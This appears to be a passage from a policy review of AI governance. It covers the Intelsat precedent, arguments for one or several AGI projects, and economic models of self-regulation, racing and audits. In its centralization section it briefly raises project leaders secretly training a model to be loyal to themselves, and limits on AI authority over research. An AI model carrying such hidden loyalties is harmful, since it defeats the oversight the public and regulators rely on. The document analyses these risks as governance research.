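In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Its design suited the profitable routes to Europe but needed ground stations that were too expensive for poorer countries. The US government wanted to connect those countries to win them over from the Soviet Union, and it wanted a quick victory in the space race. It also disliked the prospect of an AT&T monopoly. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company mandated to build a global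 system together with other countries. Telecommunications carriers received half the shares and the general public the other half. Of the fifteen directors, six represented the carriers, six represented the public shareholders and three were appointed by the president. Comsat was partly a consortium of firms under public oversight, although the president's directors could not win a vote without support from the others.

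Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. Members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

Each member's votes, like its investment, depended on how much it expected to use the system. The estimates were based on telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls such as those to Hawaii, which helped the United States. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent, which meant winning some European support. If 60 days passed without agreement on matters such as budgets, contracts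 or launches, it needed only another 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American control partly because the interim agreements provided for a renegotiation. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes, and Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat then lost business to domestic and regional satellites, and later to fibre-optic cables. By the 1990s the Cold War was over and rich countries had little reason to keep supporting Intelsat. It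 became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead may choose to share control and can reach an agreement quickly. It also shows that a joint project can change which technology gets built. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations than AT&T's design needed. Forethought hopes that an AGI project could similarly favour safer applications.

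AI differs from satellites in some large ways. The US government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled the rockets, so no American company could launch a satellite without its help, whereas AI companies already own most of the relevant chips. AGI would also matter more to armed forces, which makes governments less willing to share it. America's allies have more bargaining power than they did in 1964 because they help make chips. That could win them better terms, but it could also slow the negotiations.

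The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest part to copy. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink and the other members' bargaining position to improve. AGI could instead widen the American lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines what happens to the whole world, and gives power back only if it chooses to. Forethought's draft treaty nevertheless allows permanent arrangements to wait until five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then America's partners might have little to bargain with except their kill switches.

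Intelsat also had no reason to hold its technology back. Its success is evidence that a joint project can build a technology quickly, but not that such a project would stop building a dangerous one.

### One project or several

**Racing.** A single project would ease the competitive pressure to skimp on safety, because it could slow down without handing the lead to a rival. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but doubts the benefit would be very large. Teams inside the project might race each other, and governments could instead regulate several companies. Competitors also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A supporter of centralization could answer that each additional developer adds another chance that someone builds a dangerous system, and that regulators would have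 to restrain all of them at once.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the West a longer lead and so more time to pause. But China might pool its chips too, and a large government project might be slow. It would also be hard to pause at the crucial moment if politicians had promoted it as a way to beat China. Belfield is more confident of a clear lead because the United States and its allies make nearly all the best chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that an advantage in chips does not guarantee a comfortable lead in models.

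**Security.** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company's security was likely to stop organized criminals or disloyal employees. Protection against a foreign state might require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal phones. A company that adopted these measures alone would lose staff to its competitors, so Belfield thinks government would have to impose them. But government could impose them on several companies, not just on a single project. A single project would also be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks sooner. Forethought concluded in a 2024 note that centralization would probably do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

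**Concentration of power.** Rival developers have the expertise to recognize faults in each other's systems and a reason to publicize them. Without rivals, the leaders of a single project could more easily conceal mistakes or secretly train a model to be loyal to themselves. Customers would probably get worse access to advanced AI, and the project would have closer ties to the White House than several companies would. One remedy is to let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but politicians could cancel that arrangement, while separate developers would have to compete anyway. *AI centralization and the one ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, but concedes that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

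Belfield expects allies to provide some of the missing scrutiny. The Manhattan Project hid its budget from Congress and the vice president. Hiding it would be much harder in a project that needed money from several countries and private investors. But allies would need their own engineers inside the project to notice a technical fault. Bostrom relies instead on the company and the government to check each other, and on wealthy and influential shareholders to resist a government takeover. But these shareholders might resist an expensive safety pause just as strongly.

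A rival state that expected a Western project to give its enemies a decisive advantage might try to steal the project's models or blockade Taiwan. Belfield argues that an allied project would be less alarming than a purely American one, because a president planning a surprise attack would first have to persuade the allies and companies. The project could also show adversaries edited versions of its risk assessments. Bostrom would let Chinese investors buy shares, though he doubts that this would currently persuade China to give up its own projects. Hausenloy and colleagues would invite China to join. They would let many countries take part in the moratorium but few in the most sensitive research, because wide membership makes secrets harder to keep.

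### Safeguards for a centralized project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has taken control of AGI development and asks how to make that less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should do so. Under her proposal, technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and each time the effective computing power used in training grew by a set factor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had set that factor at two, four and six respectively in their own safety frameworks.

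Either engineers or leaders could call an emergency pause. At formal checkpoints, work would continue only if the project had positive evidence that the next stage was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to reject a new training run. The board would also limit how much authority AI systems had over the research. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Other staff would plan for crises such as a stolen model, a foreign military threat or an attempted power grab inside the project.

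Employees could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to record and resolve each one. This could replace some of the scrutiny that rivals provide, but only if employees trusted the people above them. The board is also vulnerable because *Trump v. Slaughter* might let the president dismiss its members.

Forethought's 2024 note describes the overall effect of centralization as very uncertain, but gives a best guess that it would be harmful, because no plan the authors had seen seemed robust enough to restrain a project once it became very powerful. The group's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project over a purely American one or regulated private companies. The proposed design would do more to restrain the United States than an ordinary national project would, but the note still raises concerns about bureaucracy, an untested form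 of government and concentrated power.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim to have settled the debate. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. Bostrom's model is closest to the present system, so it is the easiest to adopt but would do the least to end the race between companies, unless the government chose one of them to win.

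## What economic theory predicts

A consortium can restrain its members only if they have a reason to want restraint, or if a government gives them one. Most economic models of such reasons describe stockbrokers, polluters or manufacturers, so how well they apply to a few very large AI developers depends on the models' assumptions.

### Shared reputation and free riding

Suppose five companies run the same kind of plant, and an accident at any one of them would cost each company 100, because customers and legislators would turn against the whole industry. One company can pay 4 for a safety measure that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The measure saves that company an expected 1 (one percent of 100), so it declines. But the measure would also save each of the other four an expected 1, for a total expected saving of 5, which is more than the measure costs.

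If all five operators adopt the measure, each pays 4 and gains 5. Each would do better by letting the other four adopt it, gaining 4 and paying nothing. Every operator is therefore tempted to free ride, so nobody adopts the measure. Promises alone don't change these payoffs, but a binding pact does, as long as a member who breaks it loses more than the 3 it gains by cheating. American nuclear operators, whom Joseph Rees studied after Three Mile Island, are the standard example of an industry in this position.

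Suppose another measure costs 8 and lowers the risk by the same one percentage point, but also spares people outside the industry an expected loss of 10. The measure is worth 15 to society but only 5 to the operators, so they decline it even if their pact is binding and nobody free rides.

Public oversight therefore has two jobs. The first is to compel membership and back up penalties, which the industry will welcome because it helps operators do what they already want. The second is to get operators to adopt measures that cost more than 5 but are worth up to 15, which is harder because the industry won't welcome it. A power to approve or reject members' proposals won't achieve this, since no member will propose such a measure. The authority needs the power to write rules itself, and its own estimate of what outsiders stand to lose.

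Courts could in principle achieve the same result by making the operator pay for the damage. The measure would then save its buyer 11, so the buyer would pay 8 for it without any pact. But if cutting the risk of an accident by one percentage point saves outsiders an expected 10, the accident would cost them 1,000, and the operator may be unable to pay that much (lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof").

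The case for a pact depends on an accident at one firm hurting every firm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects something like this in frontier AI, where an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. That is plausible for a catastrophe that harms people who never bought the product, but less so for ordinary failures. If one company's chatbot leaks private messages, its customers may move to a competitor, which then has no reason to help prevent such leaks.

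Free riding also depends on the size of the firms. If a single firm bore 450 of the industry's total loss of 500, it would gain 4.5 from the first measure and buy it alone. A few very large developers will probably free ride less than many small ones would, and a pact among them should be easier to negotiate and police. But however few firms there are, they still leave outsiders' losses out of their calculations.

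Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would then lose money as well as reputation when another had an accident, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect them all. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to form unless government requires developers to buy this insurance.

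### The threat of government enforcement

A self-regulator may also do too little to protect its members' customers. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models customers who give brokers money to invest. Only the broker sees how an investment turned out, so a broker can falsely report a failure and keep the difference. Customers can discourage this by paying a large bonus for reported successes or by relying on someone to investigate reported failures. The more often reported failures are investigated, the smaller the bonus has to be.

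Brokers prefer large bonuses, so a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that serves its members investigates less often than customers would choose. Weak enforcement works rather like a price agreement, because it lets competing brokers earn more without discussing prices.

Government can also investigate, although its investigations cost more. Van Koten (2018) works through an example in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*. Each cell below lists the brokers' payoff first, then the payoff to the customers, whose interests the government represents. The percentages are the shares of reported failures that are investigated.

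| | Government adds none | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO investigates none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO investigates 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO investigates 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Without government oversight, the SRO investigates 32 percent, because that gives the brokers their highest payoff in the first column, 17. With oversight, the government sees the SRO's choice and then responds. If the SRO does nothing, the government investigates 67 percent and the brokers get 8. If the SRO investigates 32 percent, the government investigates another 32 percent and the brokers get 10. If the SRO investigates 67 percent, the government adds nothing and the brokers get 11. The SRO therefore chooses 67 percent, which raises the customers' payoff from 7 to 13.

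This depends on the government seeing how strict the SRO is before deciding what to do. Van Koten considers an SRO that can announce that it will investigate 67 percent and then do less. If the government believed the announcement and stayed away, the SRO would cut its investigations to 32 percent and receive a payoff of 17. The only stable outcome is that the SRO does nothing and the government investigates 67 percent, which leaves both sides worse off, with payoffs of 8 and 6. Most pairs of participants in van Koten's laboratory test eventually reached this outcome. A fairly light remedy is for the government to check that the SRO does what it announced and punish it if it doesn't.

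That is a strong argument for auditing an AI standards body, not just approving its rules, because outsiders may not learn how rigorous a safety test was until a model fails. Van Koten also cites earlier theoretical work in which an SRO has an incentive to cover up violations it detects.

A weak threat also achieves less. An agency that found investigations very expensive would want fewer of them, so the SRO would have to match only that lower number. An agency without the staff to test frontier models is in this position.

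Other assumptions fit AI less well. The model's government cares only about customers, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The model's brokers are numerous and compete for business, which is why lax enforcement is so valuable to them. A few very large AI developers already have some power over prices, so they would gain less from lax enforcement in that way, but easy tests would still save them time and money.

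In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), the same economists model a market in which customers can also punish agents with bad records. Even an honest SRO can leave these customers worse off, because its investigations can displace their punishments. A certificate from an AI standards body might similarly persuade business customers to stop checking models themselves.

### Forestalling legislation, and capture

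Firms may also restrain themselves to prevent a law from being passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) builds on the fact that political campaigns cost the public time and money. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 10. If firms voluntarily take measures worth 21, the law would add only 9, and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public gets 21, slightly more than the 20 it would have gained by campaigning. But if the campaign would cost 25, measures worth just over 5 are enough to prevent it, so this kind of self-regulation is strong only where the public can organize at low cost.

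The result holds only if the public has a fair idea of what a law would achieve. Even experts disagree about what a law on AI would achieve, which makes a modest offer harder to recognize as modest. The small number of developers also makes the offer easier to arrange. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that modest environmental programs dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter laws, most strongly when every company in the industry joined. Universal membership solves the free-rider problem, but it may also be the cheapest way for developers to avoid a stricter law.

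Companies can also influence the law. De Bettignies and Robinson describe settings where firms lobby for bad rules and then profit from behaving better than the rules require. In those settings, whether voluntary good conduct helps society depends on how expensive it is to capture politicians.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A licensing rule might earn three firms $100 million each by keeping out competitors, and cost each of 100 million customers $5. The customers would lose $500 million and the firms would gain $300 million, but each firm would spend heavily to get the rule and hardly anyone would campaign to save $5. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later added that regulators know things about the industry that the legislature doesn't, and that firms will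 offer them favours or future jobs to withhold some of that information.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* applies this theory to a central AI regulator, which would struggle not to defer to the companies' expertise. Ball also points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors, and that many other interest groups would try to influence such a regulator.

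Firms can also free ride on each other's lobbying, so the conditions that help a few large developers agree on safety also help them agree on what to ask of government. A consortium would give them staff and regular meetings for both. Public attention limits regulatory capture. AI gets plenty of attention, but the public probably doesn't follow details such as where a standards body sets the pass mark for a particular test.

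### When joint research increases research

Research raises a different problem, because a firm that pays for it may end up helping its competitors. Economists call the part of the results that benefits other firms without payment a spillover. The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. It has two firms, which first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce:

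- The market price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output.
- Firm 1's cost per unit is A − x₁ − βx₂, where x₁ is its own research, x₂ is the other firm's research, and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. Firm 2's cost has the same form.
- Research costs each firm γx²/2, so each additional unit of research is more expensive than the last.

If each firm chooses its research alone, each does

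x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research jointly, to maximize their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The formulas differ only in that 1 + β replaces 2 − β. Cooperation therefore increases research when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, that is, when β is greater than one half.

The reason is that in the second stage, when firm 1 does one more unit of research, firm 2's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1, where β is the spillover. With a spillover of 0.2, this factor is −0.6. Firm 1's research mostly makes it a tougher competitor, so firms that share a research budget will cut back on research because it hurts one of them. With a spillover of 0.8, the factor is +0.6, and firm 2 gains from firm 1's research. Firm 1 takes that gain into account only when the two firms decide together.

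Taking a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4, the model gives the following amounts of research per firm, with total output in brackets:

| | Spillover 0.2 | Spillover 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Compete in research and sales | 11.4 (75.8) | 7.6 (75.8) |
| Cooperate in research only | 7.2 (72.5) | 12.2 (81.3) |
| Cooperate in research and sales | 8.2 (54.9) | 14.1 (62.7) |
| Best for society | 18.3 (122.0) | 37.8 (168.1) |

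Cooperation raises research by about 60 percent in the high-spillover case but cuts it by more than a third in the low-spillover case. Firms that also coordinate sales do more research than firms that cooperate in research alone, because they keep more of the profit from it, but they sell much less. Their lower sales support the usual legal compromise, which lets rivals run a laboratory together but not agree on prices. No private arrangement produces as much research as would be best for society.

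The result depends on the size of the spillover, which the model holds fixed. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that the way research is organized can change the spillover, and that a spillover (β) of 1 corresponds to perfect sharing, for instance in an integrated laboratory. Firms that start with a spillover of 0.2 and each do 11.4 units of research would each do 14.3 in a joint laboratory that shared everything. A consortium whose members actually share their findings can therefore increase research even where pooling budgets alone would reduce it.

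According to the correction, generic, early-stage research also tends to spill over more than applied development. Safety research may therefore spill over more than capability research, meaning work that makes AI models more powerful, though this is an inference and not a result of the economic model. Developers publish many safety methods but guard their training recipes, and preventing an accident protects every firm's reputation. Trout likewise expects developers to do too little safety research because so much of the benefit goes to others. If safety research does spill over more, a joint safety laboratory would increase it, while joint capability research might slow capability progress unless the members shared their results fully.

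The inference may not hold. Some safety work, such as training models to follow instructions reliably, also improves the product, so a company may want to keep that work to itself. Rivals' ability to catch up within months suggests that capabilities also spill over.

The model's assumption of only two firms is less of a problem, since other economists have extended the result to a wide class of industries with several competitors. The assumption that the firms are equal in size is more doubtful. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, extend the model to unequal firms. A developer with a clear lead would contribute more knowledge to a consortium than it received, and might well stay out. The model also treats research purely as a way to cut costs and leaves out any danger from the technology itself, so a regulator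 cannot use it to judge whether more capability research is desirable.

### Races to build a dangerous technology

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the danger at the centre. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Cutting safety therefore helps a team win, though it matters less if μ is large.
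- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where s is the level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds ε to the probability of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams, n, or the enmity between them rises.

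With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the risk here because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close must cut corners to stay ahead. However, extra teams and extra information do not always increase the risk. Extra teams reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, since a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help, which supports a joint project.

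These results assume that developers compete for a single prize, that each chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to rivals, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. These assumptions would fit a market with a few large developers if the first to reach some threshold gained a decisive and permanent lead. They fit the present market poorly, because several companies release one model after another and any of them could cause an accident. But the effect of the number of firms does not depend entirely on these assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected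 value for them.

Letting firms respond to each other changes the result about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. If the danger of racing, suitably averaged, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain a safe pace but not constant racing. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible.

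With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint possible. Between the cutoffs, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, so a consortium might help just by leading both firms to expect restraint. Below the lower cutoff, an agreement would need outside enforcement.

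A firm that can hide its progress has more reason to cheat, because it can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. In part of the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint lasts only if companies reveal their abilities by releasing their models soon enough. This is a reason to let inspectors see internal models. In the 2013 model, learning that a rival is close pushes firms to take risks because they choose only once. When firms can respond to a rival's acceleration with their own, being watched discourages them from accelerating.

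The restraint the model predicts depends on both firms knowing roughly where the safe limit is and fearing the same disaster. A few large developers can probably watch each other better than many small ones, but they disagree about where the limit is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, so a lagging firm may be the hardest to hold to an agreement.

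*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs advancing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take an estimated 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If the labs still race but each must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, so a voluntary pledge achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. By the same logic, the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 could make development safer but would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

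Labs in the model race because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others and each wants the prize for coming first. The prize accounts for most of the racing, partly because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and then sets the strength of that incentive at whatever level makes labs race that fast. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

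In theory, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. A consortium that shared everything among its members should slow them similarly, but not a rival outside it. In practice, labs share more slowly and less completely. Like the pact among five plant operators, the coordinated pace reflects only the participants' own potential losses, so a pace that also took everyone else's losses into account could be slower still.

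## Experiments and statistical comparisons

Most of the models above assume that whoever inspects a firm reports honestly. Four economists tested whether private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat do, and whether new rules on who chooses, pays and checks them would affect how honestly they report.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the plant's emissions and report to the state regulator. Under strict formal rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the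 most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
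- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, probably because inventing such a reading costs less than taking a real one and attracts little attention.

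| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of auditors' "compliant" readings over the colleges', all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how much chance could have affected the estimate, was about 16 to 31 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

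Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. That estimate is less secure because it depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants in the old system. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the economists cap the most extreme readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

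More honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, probably because those plants were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent.

The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could simply take the higher fees if nobody checked their work, and checks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won auditors customers. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus began. But all those plants became eligible at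 the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

The researchers in the Gujarat experiment had raised the money for the central fund for the study. An industry consortium could run a similar fund, which would stop an AI developer from directly rewarding a lenient auditor. But the auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, and the experiment did not test whether they would stay honest if every developer wanted easier audits.

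Gujarat had other advantages that frontier AI lacks. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part. Random assignment does little if only two or three evaluators can do the work. Another team in Gujarat could also repeat a reading in much the same conditions. In AI, a second team could rerun a fixed benchmark easily enough, but repeating a long expert investigation of a model would be much harder.

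Credit ratings provide a smaller piece of evidence about payment. Strobl and Xia, in a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, compared the ratings that companies received from an agency they paid with the ratings the same companies received from an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Agencies can disagree for many reasons, such as using different methods, but it is less obvious why those reasons would matter more when more business was at stake, unless valuable clients were also harder to rate.

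Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams inside one rating agency that assessed the same complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. The comparison holds the agency constant but covers only one agency and one notoriously difficult product. It suggests that separating inspectors from the people who win business can help even within one organization.

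### Inspecting the financial auditors

American financial auditors policed themselves for nearly 25 years through peer review. Every three years, an audit firm chose a reviewer, usually another audit firm, to examine its work. In December 2001, Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron. Congress responded the next year by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sends its own inspectors. The PCAOB is formally a private body, but the SEC appoints its board and must approve its budget and rules. It is funded by a levy on listed companies, not directly by the audit firms it inspects.

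The effects of these inspections are difficult to measure using American data alone. The conference paper *Blind Spots* explains that every American auditor of listed companies became open to inspection, and that inspections began alongside other reforms in the same law. But some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with auditors the PCAOB could inspect.

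Lamoreaux found that auditors open to PCAOB inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business, and reported more serious flaws in clients' financial controls, than auditors who were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating reported profits. There was no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before the inspection program began. The main reason to doubt that inspection caused the differences is that governments decided which auditors were open to it, and a government that cooperated with the PCAOB may have been tightening other rules at about the same time. The effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Extra warnings alone could also mean that auditors had become more cautious without becoming more accurate, so the evidence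 on manipulated profits is better evidence that audits improved.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries whose shares did not trade in the United States but whose auditors had registered with the PCAOB. Audits of these companies improved after the first inspections, even though the PCAOB's task was to protect American investors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that the inspection regime affected at different dates. Investors reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the regime applied, which suggests that they trusted the figures more, though that trust may have been mistaken.

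An audit firm's internal inspections may do less to improve its general habits. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that partners at the largest American firms could predict when an internal inspection would happen and which of their audits it would cover. Their teams then concentrated on that audit. An AI developer that knows which model an inspector will examine, and when, could likewise concentrate on that model.

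### Were the peer reviews worthless?

The old peer reviews of audit firms look far too lenient. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) covers 1,982 reviews from 1997 to 2007. Reviewers gave a clean opinion in 96.8 percent of them and the worst grade in only ten. Firms that received a bad opinion were also more likely to choose a different reviewer next time.

Even so, the reviews contained useful information. In an earlier study of about a thousand reviews, Hilary and Lennox found that firms with clean opinions gained clients in the following year and firms with bad ones lost them. PCAOB inspectors also seem to have used the industry's reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among the firms inspected in 2004 that already had a peer review, 12.2 percent had received a bad opinion, compared with 2.9 percent in 2005 and zero in the next two years.

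Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports and found no detectable effect on audit firms' market share, which they attribute to what the reports leave out. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. It also gives no overall grade, whereas peer reviewers disclosed such criticisms and graded the firm. Secrecy may encourage firms to admit and fix their faults, but it gives clients less reason to leave a bad firm.

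Market share is an imperfect test because it reflects what clients believe and want. A client that does not want a strict auditor might even be put off by a good report. In 2007, Gunny and Zhang used the quality of clients' reported earnings instead and reached roughly the opposite result. Accounting violations in PCAOB reports were associated with worse earnings quality, but peer review opinions were not. The evidence that peer review worked is therefore weaker than clients' reactions suggest.

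After public inspections began, many audit firms dropped out of peer review, and those with the worst earlier reviews were the most likely to leave. A later comparison of members with non-members would therefore have made the members look better, even if membership had improved nothing.

Another reason the PCAOB's results are now hard to interpret is that the Big Four firms, which audit companies worth about 80 percent of the US stock market, have recently had surprisingly good inspection reports. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms have improved or whether a deregulatory SEC has made the PCAOB more lenient. Outsiders can only guess, because the PCAOB's internal processes are secret. Any AI standards body that reports rising scores will face the same suspicion unless someone else can repeat at least some of its tests.

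### When firms change regulator

Researchers can also compare firms that change regulators with firms that don't. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, moved midsize American investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators, while larger advisers stayed with the SEC. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) found that client complaints against the advisers who moved rose, relative to those who stayed, by 30 to 40 percent of the usual rate.

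Complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources, which fits weaker supervision better than the possibility that clients might have found it easier to complain to a regulator nearby. Still, complaints are not proof of misconduct. Both regulators in this study were public, so it provides no direct evidence about self-regulation. It does suggest that moving supervision to an understaffed agency can do harm even if the rules change little, which matters for proposals to put a small federal office in charge of an AI industry body.

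### The chemical industry's voluntary program

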